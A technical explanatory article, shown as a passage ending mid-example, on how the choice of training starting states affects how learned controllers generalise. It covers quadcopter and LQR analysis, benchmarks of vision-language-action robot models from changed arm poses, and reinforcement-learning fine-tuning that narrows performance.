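# Choosing the starting states on which learned controllers are trained

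## Controllers, starting states and why training uses few of them

A controller is a rule that maps the state of a system to an action. For example, an aircraft's autopilot reads height and speed and moves the control surfaces. Engineers derive conventional controllers from equations. A learned controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is a function with many adjustable parameters, usually a neural network. A training program tunes the parameters by running the system repeatedly or by copying recorded behaviour. An engineer picks the state in which each training run begins (the "start" for short), or leaves it at whatever the simulator or lab bench provides. In use, the controller takes over in whatever state the system happens to be in, so good behaviour from the training starts can be a poor guide to how it will perform.

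Choosing good starting states for training is a problem in both control engineering and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical score). It arises in training controllers for robot arms, chemical plants, electric motors, aircraft and cars.

### A quadcopter that must hover

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, trained a neural network controller to fly a simulated quadcopter, a 27-gram drone with four rotors, to a point at a height of one metre and hold it there. The state consists of twelve numbers, which are three coordinates, three tilt angles, and the rates at which those six are changing. The action consists of four motor speeds, each between zero and about 21,700 revolutions per minute. Every 0.02 seconds the controller reads the state and sets the motor speeds, and the laws of motion determine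 the next state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a time limit, a success or a failure, and here it lasts fifty steps, or one second of flight. A reset puts the drone into a chosen starting state before the next episode.

The score of an episode is its cost, here a weighted squared distance from the target:

$$C_\pi(s_0)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=0}^{H}\sum_{d=1}^{12}\alpha_d^2\,\bigl(s_h[d]-s^*[d]\bigr)^2$$

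Here $\pi$ is the controller, $s_0$ is the starting state, $s_h$ is the state after $h$ steps, $s^*$ is the target, and $H$ is 50. The weight $\alpha_d^2$ is 1 for the coordinates and 0.01 for the tilts and velocities, so an error in position adds far more to the cost than an error of the same size in tilt or velocity. Many papers use a reward instead, which is the negative of a cost, so higher is better.

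### One controller, two scores

$C_\pi(s_0)$ belongs to one start. Training aims at a low average over a start distribution $\rho$, the probabilities with which starts come up:

$$J_\rho(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho}\bigl[C_\pi(s_0)\bigr]$$

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the same average, with rewards in place of costs, for robot arms in *CRONOS*, and *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) uses it for chemical plants. The start distribution is easy to overlook in these formulas, but it is part of the task. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition of a control task, which has six parts, including the start distribution, the reward and the laws of motion. Strictly speaking, an engineer who trains a controller on one start distribution and deploys it on another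 has therefore trained it for a different task.

Call the two distributions $\rho_{\text{train}}$ and $\rho_{\text{use}}$. For a fixed controller the scores differ by

$$J_{\text{use}}(\pi)-J_{\text{train}}(\pi)=\sum_{s_0}\bigl(\rho_{\text{use}}(s_0)-\rho_{\text{train}}(s_0)\bigr)\,C_\pi(s_0)$$

A start with zero probability in training drops out of the training score entirely, however badly the controller does from it.

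Razin and colleagues trained a quadcopter controller on seven starts, all level and motionless: three directly in line with the target vertically, at heights of 0.75, 1 and 1.25 metres, and four at 0.75 metres, displaced by 0.25 metres to one side or another. After one second of flight from each of these starts, the drone was almost at rest at 1.00 metres. They then tested the same controller from five starts at a height of 0.5 metres. Four of these flights ended at heights between 0.88 and 1.04 metres. The fifth, which started 0.25 metres to one side of the target, ended at 0.50 metres, with the drone pitched over by about 40 degrees and falling at more than 3 metres per second. The flight from the matching start on the opposite side ended at 1.02 metres.

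Applying the cost weights to the final states in the paper gives an average cost of about 0.0006 over the seven training starts and about 0.13 over the five others, with nearly all of the latter coming from the one fall. Comparing raw scores requires some care because a drone that starts lower has farther to climb, so even a perfect controller would accumulate a higher cost over the whole episode. That does not explain the fall, though, and nothing in the training score indicated that it would happen.

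### Unseen starts, changed dynamics, changed sensing

People often speak of a controller failing "in new conditions", which runs together three changes that call for different remedies. One step of control looks like this:

$$a_h=\pi\bigl(g(s_h)\bigr),\qquad s_{h+1}=f(s_h,a_h)$$

The sensors $g$ turn the state into readings, the controller $\pi$ turns the readings into an action $a_h$, and the dynamics $f$ turn the state and action into the next state. An unseen starting state changes $s_0$ but not $f$ or $g$.

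A heavier load changes $f$. Under the simulator's constants, each motor must turn at about 14,500 revolutions per minute for the drone to hover. A load of a fifth of the drone's weight raises that to about 15,900, so the old setting is too weak everywhere, including at the training starts. Moving the camera changes $g$. The drone's position and the way it flies stay the same, but the picture that reaches the controller no longer matches the position.

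Good experiments separate changes in starting state from other changes. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, varied the starting joint angles of simulated walking robots and pointed out that this does not change the dynamics, unlike earlier work that altered mass and limb length. *POIL* (2026), a method for teaching a robot arm from a single demonstration, tests unfamiliar arm poses and changed viewpoints separately. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests unfamiliar starting poses separately from unfamiliar objects, and reports that performance drops sharply in both tests for policies trained only on real demonstrations.

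The separation is less clean than the formula suggests when a robot uses cameras. Jung and Park (2026) note in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* that moving a robot's arms before an episode also changes what its cameras show, because the arms are in the picture and some cameras are on the wrists. If success drops after such a change, an engineer cannot tell from the drop alone whether the joint readings or the images caused it.

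If training draws starts at random from a continuous range, nearly every start in use will be new, but most will be close to starts used in training. Statisticians call good performance on these in-distribution generalisation. Good control from starts outside the trained set or distribution is extrapolation. For the quadcopter, a start at a height of 0.9 metres and 0.1 metres to the side lies among the training starts, while one at a height of 0.5 metres lies below them all. A drone that is tilted or moving when the controller takes over is outside the training distribution wherever it is, because every training start was level and still.

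How far a test's starting states go beyond the training range is worth checking case by case. In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) trained a controller to rescue a skidding car from starting states with up to 20 degrees of sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it travels) and up to 45 degrees per second of rotation. Their 294 test starts reach 79.6 degrees and 744.8 degrees per second. The grid is coarse, so only 6 of the 294 fall inside the trained range on every quantity. Speed and heading always stay within that range, so the test is severe for skids but doesn't cover unfamiliar speeds. *Race to Recovery* handles uncertainty about tyres and actuators separately, by perturbing those parameters during training, because that uncertainty concerns $f$.

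### How three kinds of training use starts

Policy gradient is the most direct. The program runs the current controller from each start in the training set $S$, measures the cost, works out how the cost would change with each parameter $w$, and takes a small step of size $\eta$ downhill:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s_0\in S}\nabla_w C_w(s_0)$$

The sum has one term for each training start in $S$ and none for any other start. Training may still improve control from the other starts, because episodes pass through states outside $S$ and the same parameters govern the actions in every state. Razin and colleagues suspect that an informed choice of training starts could greatly improve control from the other starts.

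Imitating demonstrations does not require a cost function for the task. A person or an existing controller performs the task while a recorder stores states and actions, and the network is trained to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. Starting states matter because they determine which states are recorded. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, explains that a close fit is not enough because each action affects the next state, so a slightly misaligned grasp can lead to a state that no demonstration contains. Success then depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the robot encounters in use.

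A controller can also learn by copying an optimal-control solver instead of a human. *Reset-Free Guided Policy Search* (Montgomery, Ajay and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual procedure at the time. The engineer fixes a few starting states, and the system runs several times from each. For each start, the program fits a linear model to the motion around those runs and uses it to optimise a local controller that works only from there. A neural network then learns to match all the local controllers, and the cycle repeats. Every extra start requires another batch of runs and another optimisation, which encourages engineers to use few. Montgomery and colleagues attributed the network's limited generalisation to the small number of starts, and proposed drawing starts at random and grouping similar runs afterwards.

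### Why the list of starts stays short

A simulator can be set to any state without effort, but on hardware somebody has to reset the scene, for example by putting a cup back on the table. Wu and colleagues give this labour as a reason why reinforcement learning has not spread to real robots at scale. Schenke and Wallscheid (2021), who work on electric motors, observe in *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration* that bringing a real industrial plant to a chosen starting state is also slow and complicated. They assume that an older, cruder controller is available to steer the plant there, perhaps with a small error.

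Automation is reducing the labour of resets. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) reset real robots. For delicate jobs, they place the robot directly at the start of the hardest phase, such as the moment before a pin goes into its hole, which concentrates practice where it is needed. This does not by itself make the starting states more varied.

Demonstrations cover few starting states because the person teaching the robot begins from wherever is comfortable. Wu and colleagues report that episodes in two of the large collections used to train general-purpose robot policies typically begin from one fixed arm pose. Jung and Park trained a humanoid to pick up an apple with the nearer hand. Their earlier training set had 306 episodes but only two starting poses, each tied to a particular position of the apple. A network trained on such data can choose a hand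 from the pose of the arms and hardly use the image of the apple. They replaced the two poses with eight, each paired with apples on both sides, and robustness improved substantially.

Simulated training could avoid these problems but often doesn't, because simulators come with default starting states. In the walking benchmarks that Reda and colleagues examined, every joint angle begins within 0.1 of zero, so the robot starts in nearly the same posture each time. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues had already criticized such set-ups in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) for producing controllers that can follow one trajectory and do little else. Reda and colleagues found that broader starts slowed learning and lowered the final score on most of their robots, so researchers have an incentive to keep the defaults, which usually make their results look better.

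Some starting states are also risky to set up on real hardware. An untrained controller can drive a motor past its limits, and Schenke and Wallscheid assume an emergency shutdown that ends the episode when this happens. Training from a skid on a real road requires first making a car skid. Even with a one-tenth-scale car, Ilie and colleagues' 179 physical test runs covered only three starts, compared with 294 in simulation.

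Like training, tests often cover only a narrow range of starting states. Jung and Park list several evaluations of robot policies that fix the starting pose, including most tasks in the evaluation of OpenVLA, a widely used general-purpose policy. Fixing the pose makes comparisons fair and repeatable, but a high score may then hold only for that pose.

### Three starts that training would miss

In Wu and colleagues' usual set-up for training a robot arm to tidy a table, each object starts an episode at one of 16 fixed positions. In a working kitchen, the next task begins where the last one ended, with the arm stretched out over a plate and the carrot wherever it was dropped. When Wu and colleagues ran simulated tasks one after another in this way, the objects scattered more and more widely, until some were beyond the arm's reach. No controller could succeed from those last states, but the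 earlier ones are ordinary household states that the 16 positions leave out.

*HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) studies the start-up of a simulated polymerisation reactor, a vessel in which small molecules link into chains and give off heat. The controller learns from 100 logged runs of 100 hours each. The runs differ in sensor noise and in how aggressively the logging controller acted, but all start with solvent and raw material at 350 kelvin, no polymer, and none of the initiator that starts the reaction. If a plant shuts down halfway through a run and restarts, the vessel already holds initiator and polymer, possibly at a quite different temperature. The logs contain such mixtures only as later stages of a normal run. A controller that doses initiator as if the vessel were fresh adds more to a reaction already under way and risks thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the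 reaction and the reaction makes more heat.

For a car, the missing starting state is a skid already in progress. Ilie and colleagues first trained their controller to race, starting every episode at rest on the centreline of the track, and had to add skidding starts in a second round of training. Training also leaves out less extreme states. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows a car that starts near the edge of the road, where a policy trained on expert driving steers too little and lets the car drift off the road. Expert logs rarely contain this situation because experts seldom get into it.

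A controller can sometimes recover from states outside the range of its training starts. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) trained a simulated car on demonstrations that began within 0.25 metres and 3 degrees of the ideal lane position, and reports that the trained car left the road, steered back and carried on. This evidence is anecdotal, with no success rate. The paper proposes releasing the car from offsets of up to 3 metres and 30 degrees and plotting where it stops recovering.

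## How trained controllers perform from unseen starts

Researchers reported that learned controllers can perform poorly from unseen starts years before anyone measured the problem on modern robot controllers. Rajeswaran and colleagues found in 2017 that simulated robots trained from more varied starts could recover from large pushes. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, treated the problem as overfitting, in which a model fits its training sample and little else, and argued for more diverse training as the remedy. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a program trained to play a video game into states slightly different from those it reached by itself. The program chose poor actions there, although nobody had picked the states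 to make it fail. The larger measurements are recent, and most concern simulated robot arms.

### An arm that begins in another pose

The controllers in these tests are vision-language-action models. Such a model takes camera images, a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and often a reading of the arm's position, and outputs the arm's next movement or a short sequence of movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, train it on many robot recordings, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the target tasks. OpenVLA, for example, was trained on more than 970,000 robot recordings before any fine-tuning.

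These models are usually tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a single robot arm. Several models succeed in more than 95% of its standard episodes. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 40 LIBERO tasks and changed one thing at a time: the arm's initial pose, the position of the fixed camera, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the sharpness of the images.

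They varied the initial pose by adding random offsets, with magnitudes from 0.1 to 0.5, to the arm's joint positions. Their appendix doesn't give a unit or specify whether the magnitude applies to each joint or to all of them together. The simulator stores joint angles in radians, which would make the offsets about 6 to 29 degrees. Six degrees is roughly the error one might expect from positioning an arm by hand, while 29 degrees in every joint would produce a clearly different posture.

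Success rates fell sharply for all ten models, from an average of about 91% to 31%. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that produces movements faster and more precisely, fell from 97.1% to 37.2%. The model π0 (pi-zero) fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. UniVLA lost the least, falling from 95.2% to 50.3%. Moving the fixed camera lowered average success by about as much, while a new background lowered it by about 23 points.

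Fei and colleagues then tried to fix the weaknesses by generating over 20,000 successful, more varied episodes and fine-tuning a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. The success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success from a changed arm pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, slightly below the 31.9% that the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT reached on the same tasks.

The new episodes included distracting objects, image noise, and new backgrounds, lights, camera angles and wordings, but no new starting arm poses. The result therefore does not rule out repairing the loss with more varied training. Fei and colleagues probably left out new poses because of how they made the episodes, which was to replay recorded actions from the original demonstrations in altered scenes and keep the runs that succeeded. Replayed actions can still work against a new background, but from a different arm pose the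 same movements are likely to miss the object. Training episodes from new poses would require new demonstrations, or a controller that can already cope with those poses.

### Newer models on the same test

Comparing newer models requires a second set of scores. For the public benchmark, Fei and colleagues discarded tasks that all or most of their models had solved, which left 10,030 tasks, of which 1,550 change the arm's pose. On this harder set, OpenVLA-OFT scores 31.9%, π0 6.0% and UniVLA 46.2%. Because the filter removed tasks the older models had solved, it slightly favors newer models, but the shifts of one to five points are small compared with the differences between models.

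*ΔWAM* (2026) lists results for many newer models alongside its own. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports another model, and Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, add two smaller ones, OTTER and their own w²VLA. As far as these papers describe the training, none of the newer models in the table needed to train on LIBERO-Plus's varied episodes to reach its score.

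| Model | Standard start, % | Changed arm pose, % | Loss, points | Source of the changed-pose score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.0 | 88.2 | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 31.9 | 65.2 | Fei and colleagues |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 44.5 | 53.1 | *ΔWAM* |
| π0, rerun | 91.3 | 40.8 | 50.5 | *ΔWAM* |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | Fei and colleagues |
| RoboSeed's model | 96.8 | 60.8 | 36.0 | *RoboSeed* |
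| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 63.3 | 35.2 | *ΔWAM* |
| ABot-M0 | 98.6 | 67.9 | 30.7 | *ΔWAM* |
| OTTER | 77.2 | 47.6 | 29.6 | Tsagkas and colleagues |
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 59.9 | 28.7 | Tsagkas and colleagues |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 77.5 | 19.4 | *ΔWAM* |
| GE-Act | 94.4 | 77.0 | 17.4 | *ΔWAM* |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 89.7 | 8.4 | *ΔWAM* |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 96.2 | 2.0 | *ΔWAM* |

The loss has shrunk, and in a few models it has nearly disappeared. π0.5, the successor to π0, loses 19 points, compared with 88 for the published π0, and X-VLA loses 8. A middle group still loses around 30 to 36 points. A model's release date explains little of this variation. π0.5 came out in April 2025, half a year before LIBERO-Plus, while Fast-WAM appeared in March 2026 and loses more than UniVLA did. Other recent models are in the middle of the range. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reaches 68.4% from changed arm poses after training only on the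 original LIBERO tasks, and *JevVLA* (2026) reaches 65.6%, against 65.0% for its baseline. JevVLA's gain is 8 tasks out of 1,550, which chance could easily explain.

The two rows for π0 show why no single row should be given too much weight. The published score from changed arm poses was 6.0%, but a rerun of the model scored 40.8%. With a moved camera, the published score was 13.8% and the rerun scored 61.0%. *ΔWAM* does not explain what differed between the two. The drop from 94% to 6% is therefore a result for one trained copy of π0 and its set-up, and is weaker evidence about the model's design.

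The best row, for ΔWAM, also needs to be interpreted with care. ΔWAM is a world action model, which learns to predict the coming video frames as well as the arm's movements. During training, a separate learned simulator estimates how the video would change if the recorded movements were slightly different, and the training penalises errors more heavily in the parts of the prediction that would change. This teaches the network about movements near the demonstrated ones without adding new starts. A score of 96.2% from changed arm poses would make this a serious alternative to choosing starts. But *ΔWAM* reports an overall success rate of 87.8%, while its scores for the seven kinds of change average about 82.8% when weighted by the benchmark's task counts. Either at least one of the printed numbers is wrong, or the tests used a different mix of tasks.

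In *AgenticRoboRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) left the vision-language-action model unchanged and instead trained a separate planner. This planner, a language model with 9 billion parameters, calls on the arm controller for one skill at a time and checks the outcome before deciding what to do next. The system succeeded from 75.2% of the changed arm poses with the trained planner, compared with 20.5% with the untrained one. Success rose by a similar amount under every other kind of change, so the planner seems to have improved in general. Liu and colleagues do not report the frozen controller's score on its own for these tasks, so its contribution to the result is unknown. Still, the system's overall success rate is 72.2%, so changed arm poses are no longer a special weakness.

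#### Other benchmarks give a less comfortable picture

*ΔWAM* also reports results from RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven kinds of change to two-arm tasks. When the arms start in changed poses, π0.5 falls from 78.4% to 27.6%, and LingBot-VA, a world action model, falls from 92.1% to 36.2%. The drops are much smaller for MOTUS (87.0% to 85.0%), X-VLA (65.6% to 65.2%) and ΔWAM (92.2% to 81.4%). A model that copes with changed starts on LIBERO can therefore fail badly on another set of tasks. The offsets may be larger on RoboTwin, which would explain part of the difference but not the large spread between models facing the same offsets.

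*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends strongly on the size of the change. The study scored π0.5 and a second model, DeepThinkVLA, by the percentage of normal performance each retained. The average for the two models ranged from 89.0% down to 13.6% depending on the arm's offset, and DeepThinkVLA retained 0% at the worst offset. The paper prints that offset as 475 degrees, which is more than a full turn and surely a misprint, so engineers can't use the curve to judge how far from the usual pose is safe.

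They then tested twelve models on a changed arm pose combined with random errors in executing movements. X-VLA retained 52.4, π0.5 retained 43.0, and none of the other ten retained more than 17.3. X-VLA's lead is less impressive because its average success on the unperturbed VLA-GAUGE tasks was only 22.9%, against 57.0% for π0.5. Xiao and colleagues made π0.5 more robust by fine-tuning it on episodes aimed at its weaknesses, but they did so for a combination of changes that did not include the arm's starting pose.

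X-VLA does well with changed starts on all three benchmarks, and the form of its commands may be part of the reason. Many models command movements relative to the arm's current position, such as "two centimetres left", whereas X-VLA commands a position to go to. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LIBERO-RIG* that this is why errors in the calibration between camera and arm barely affect X-VLA. In their explanation, it can correct the remaining error at each step, while errors in relative movements add up. The same reasoning applies to a displaced start. An arm sent to a given point gets there from anywhere nearby, but an arm that repeats memorised relative movements ends up as far off as it started.

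If so, X-VLA may be robust partly because it goes to familiar places regardless of the start, which would help less when the objects have moved. Cui and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. When they raised or lowered the table and everything on it, X-VLA's success rate was 55.5%, the lowest of the eight models they compared. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because nobody has trained two otherwise identical models with the two kinds of command and compared them from changed starts.

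### Agents moved to another room

Reinforcement learning can leave a controller able to handle fewer starting states than before. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) trained agents to follow instructions such as "go to the red ball" in small grid worlds of connected rooms. They first trained the agents to imitate expert demonstrations, then fine-tuned them with reinforcement learning on 50 fixed combinations of layout and task.

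Hamid and colleagues tested the agent by keeping the layout and task the same but changing where the agent started. They ran the imitation-trained agent 100 times with extra randomness to see which rooms it could reach, then picked ten random positions in each of those rooms. The task could still be solved from the new positions, but often by a quite different route.

The table shows success from the training starts before the arrow and from the new positions after it. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the controller. Polychromic PPO, a variant by Hamid and colleagues, rewards groups of attempts for being varied as well as successful.

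| Task set | Imitation only, % | After PPO, % | After polychromic PPO, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 70.4 → 65.0 | 89.2 → 15.3 | 92.4 → 88.7 |
| Goto | 34.2 → 30.2 | 46.2 → 21.1 | 80.2 → 60.6 |
| Pickup | 21.4 → 15.2 | 33.4 → 12.5 | 63.2 → 33.4 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 → 20.0 | 32.2 → 16.6 | 47.0 → 30.6 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 → 23.8 | 38.8 → 26.6 | 45.2 → 34.3 |

Fine-tuning with PPO improved success from the training starts in all five task sets, but in four of them it made the agent worse from the new positions. In Four Rooms, the extreme case, testing only from the training starts would have shown success rising from 70% to 89% and missed that the agent failed five times out of six when it began in another room.

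This experiment is more informative than most robot tests because the imitation-trained agent's results show how hard the new positions are. That agent lost only about five points in Four Rooms, so the difficulty of the positions cannot explain PPO's collapse. The comparison slightly favours the imitation-trained agent, since its own movements determined which rooms were eligible. But the other fine-tuned agents faced the same positions, and REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, scored 82.7% from them in Four Rooms, compared with 89.6% from the training starts. Fine-tuning from fixed starts evidently does not have to hurt performance from new positions as much as it did with PPO.

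### Losses of control and losses of sight

The robot results have the same ambiguity that Jung and Park pointed out, because moving the arm to a new starting position also changes what the wrist and fixed cameras show. The controller may fail because it locates the gripper and the bowl incorrectly, or because it has never learned which movement to make from that position.

Confusion about viewpoint does not seem to explain all of the loss from changed arm poses. Fei and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera, and its success rate still fell from 95.3% to 43.7% when the arm started in a changed pose, though this version still had to recognise the displaced arm through the fixed camera. Their fine-tuned model became very robust to a moved fixed camera but improved little from changed arm poses. X-VLA shows the opposite pattern, succeeding from 89.7% of the changed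 arm poses but in only 23.4% of the tasks with a moved camera. One would expect the two losses to rise and fall together if both came from the same confusion about viewpoint, but they vary separately in these models.

A controller can perform worse from a new starting position even when it is shown where the object is. Tsagkas and colleagues gave w²VLA the true outline of the target object in its images, taken from the simulator, because its own method of finding objects failed on some of LIBERO's crude object models. w²VLA still lost 28.7 points when the arm started elsewhere.

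However, a changed camera view can do serious harm even when the starting state stays the same. LIBERO-RIG alters only the robot's hardware and its mounting, not the arm's nominal initial state. When Cui and colleagues twisted the wrist camera's bracket by up to 15 degrees and slid it by up to 30 millimetres, average success fell from 96.9% to 67.4% for π0.5 and from 96.6% to 73.0% for OpenVLA-OFT. For π0.5, that is a bigger loss than a changed arm pose causes on LIBERO-Plus. The two tests are not equivalent, because a bent bracket spoils the view for the whole episode, whereas a displaced arm can move back to familiar poses. Still, the losses are too large to justify attributing the whole loss from changed arm poses to control.

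The closest test to a changed start in LIBERO-RIG shifts the robot's base by up to 15 centimetres and 25 degrees while the objects stay where they are. Success falls to 78.3% for π0.5, 85.9% for X-VLA and 58.9% for OpenVLA-OFT. The copy of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus's varied episodes reaches 60.8%, only 1.9 points more than the ordinary one, which again suggests that varying other conditions in training does little to help a displaced arm.

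A third possible route is the arm's reported position, which many models receive as numbers alongside the images. Two benchmarks give contradictory results on whether errors in this report matter. Cui and colleagues added errors of up to 50 millimetres and 8 degrees to the reported hand pose and found no loss on average. In a separate check, OpenVLA-OFT kept its normal 97.0% success rate on one group of tasks with the report fully corrupted. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models locate the arm from the images. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 disturbances to the standard tasks without moving the arm's start. In its tests, noise in the reported hand pose cut success to 39% of its normal level on average. None of the seven models tested, which include π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, kept more than 51% of its normal success.

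The conflict might be due to larger noise or to a difference in how the two groups feed the reading to the networks. Until it is resolved, we won't know how much unfamiliar position readings contribute to the loss in performance when starts change.

Cars raise the same difficulty, because moving a car sideways also moves its cameras. Comparable success rates for driving are also scarce. A proposed sweep of starting offsets for the simulated car in CARLA would show how success rate changes with offset, but it has not been run. Ilie and colleagues' skid tests don't measure performance from unseen starts, because their controller was trained to recover from skids.

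#### What a cleaner test would hold fixed

A test of control alone would keep the objects, instruction, camera mounts and arm mechanics the same, but replace the images with the true positions of the gripper and objects, given as numbers. The experimenters would train this controller on the same demonstrations as a version with cameras, then start both from the same displaced poses. Any drop in the numbers-only version's performance would be a failure of control. The quadcopter in the previous section shows that such failures occur, since it fell even though its controller received the exact state.

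A second comparison would isolate the effect of visual changes. The arm would start in its usual pose, and the experimenters would change only what the cameras see, as Cui and colleagues did with the bracket. They classify disturbances by whether any image changes while the arm and the objects stay in place, and tests of changed starts could use the same distinction.

For the test to be fair, the task must also be solvable from the displaced starts. Cui and colleagues checked that either a controller informed of the disturbance or at least one of the tested models could solve each of their conditions. The hardest level of LIBERO-Plus consists of tasks that none of four reference models solved, and some of these may be impossible or merely take longer than the time limit allows. A scripted controller could test this by moving the arm from each displaced pose to the usual one and then handing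 over to the learned controller, with extra time for the detour. If success returns to its normal rate, the task was feasible and the displaced start caused the failure. The same script would also be a simple remedy on a real arm with nothing in its way, but not for a skidding car or a half-filled reactor, which has no such pose to return to.

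## How exploration during training carries over to unseen starts

Training on a few starts sometimes yields a controller that also works from others. Four of the five quadcopter flights from 0.5 metres ended near the target, although every training start was higher. Razin and colleagues looked for a mathematical explanation. They argue that policy gradient improves control in the states the system passes through during training, so how well training carries over to an unseen start depends on where the system goes from the training starts. They call this movement through states exploration. The program doesn't have to search deliberately, because a badly controlled system wanders into other states by itself.

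The proofs concern the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic cost that mathematicians can analyse exactly. The theory does not directly apply to most of the robot-arm models in the previous section, which learned by imitation.

### A training cost with many solutions

In LQR the state $x_h$ is a list of $D$ numbers, and the next state is

$$x_{h+1}=Ax_h+Bu_h$$

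The matrix $A$ describes how the state $x_h$ moves by itself, and $B$ describes how the action $u_h$ changes it. The controller is a matrix $K$ that sets the action to $u_h=Kx_h$, so each step multiplies the state by $A+BK$.

The general LQR cost adds two penalties at every step, $x_h^\top Qx_h$ for being away from zero and $u_h^\top Ru_h$ for using large actions. Razin and colleagues set $R$ to zero, so actions are free, and in most of the analysis they set $Q$ to the identity matrix. The average cost over a set $S$ of training starts is then

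$$J(K;S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x_0\in S}\sum_{h=0}^{H}\bigl\|(A+BK)^h x_0\bigr\|^2$$

They also assume that $B$ is square and invertible, which lets the controller move the state anywhere in one step. No controller can change the term for $h=0$, the squared length of the start itself. The best possible controller makes every later term zero by sending each training start to zero in a single step:

$$(A+BK)\,x_0=0\quad\text{for every }x_0\in S$$

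Engineers call this deadbeat control, and in some applications it is the goal.

The condition fixes the action at each training start and at every weighted sum of training starts. If the training starts do not span the state space, some direction $v$ is orthogonal to all of them, and the condition does not determine the action for $v$. Adding a matrix that acts only along $v$ to an optimal controller's $K$ leaves its training episodes unchanged. Infinitely many controllers therefore reach the minimum training cost, so the training problem is underdetermined. One of them, $K_{\text{ext}}=-B^{-1}A$, sends every state to zero. Others send the training starts to zero but make the state grow without limit from some other starts.

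Most theoretical work on policy gradient for LQR avoids this ambiguity partly by assuming that the training starts span the state space. *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025) still requires the starts to have a positive definite second-moment matrix, which means that they vary in every direction. This assumption makes convergence easier to prove, but it excludes the problem of unseen directions.

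The other standard assumption is a penalty on actions, which sometimes removes the ambiguity even when the starts do not span the space. Bringing the state to zero in one step would incur too large a penalty, so the optimal controller does it gradually and the state passes through other points on the way. Razin and colleagues give one example where this removes the ambiguity and one where it doesn't. In both, episodes are endless and $B$, $Q$ and $R$ are the identity. If $A$ shifts each coordinate into the next, the optimal path from a single start runs through every direction, so the optimal actions along it determine $K$ completely. The state shrinks to about 0.38 of its length at each step. If $A$ is the identity, the optimal path stays on one line, and infinitely many controllers remain optimal.

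### Measuring extrapolation

Let $U$ be a set of unit-length directions, at right angles to each other and to all the training starts, that together with those starts span the space. Razin and colleagues define two measures of how badly a controller does from $U$. The optimality measure looks one step ahead:

$$E_{\text{opt}}(K)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x_0\in U}\bigl\|(A+BK)\,x_0\bigr\|^2$$

The cost measure covers the whole episode and subtracts the lowest achievable cost $J^*$:

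$$E_{\text{cost}}(K)=J(K;U)-J^*(U)$$

Both are zero for $K_{\text{ext}}$ and positive for every other controller with minimum training cost. Neither depends on the choice of directions in $U$.

Some systems drift back towards zero even without control, so a raw value of the measure means little without a comparison. Razin and colleagues compare the trained controller with a baseline, $K_{\text{no-ext}}$, that handles the training starts perfectly and applies no action along $U$. The trained controller's measure divided by the baseline's is one if training taught the controller nothing about the unseen directions, and zero if it extrapolates perfectly.

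### Two worked examples

Take two coordinates, with $e_1=(1,0)$ as the only training start and $e_2=(0,1)$ as the unseen one. Let $B$ be the identity, let episodes last two steps, and start training from $K=0$. Writing $M$ for $A+K$, the gradient of the cost is

$$\nabla J(K)=2\bigl[(M+M^\top M^2)\,x_0x_0^\top+M\,x_1x_1^\top\bigr]$$

The first part corrects the action at the start $x_0$, which affects two later states, and the second corrects the action at $x_1$, which affects only one.

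**A system that stays put.** Let $A$ be the identity. Without control the state never moves, so $x_0$ and $x_1$ are both $e_1$. The gradient is 6 in the top-left entry and zero everywhere else. A step of size 1/4 gives

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}-1.5&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A+K=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This overshoots, and the next step changes the $-0.5$ to $-0.125$. Further steps bring it to zero, which solves the training start. But every episode stays on the line through $e_1$, so training never corrects the second column of $K$. From $e_2$ the controller does nothing, no matter how long it trains. The optimality measure stays at 1 and the cost measure at 2, the same as for the baseline.

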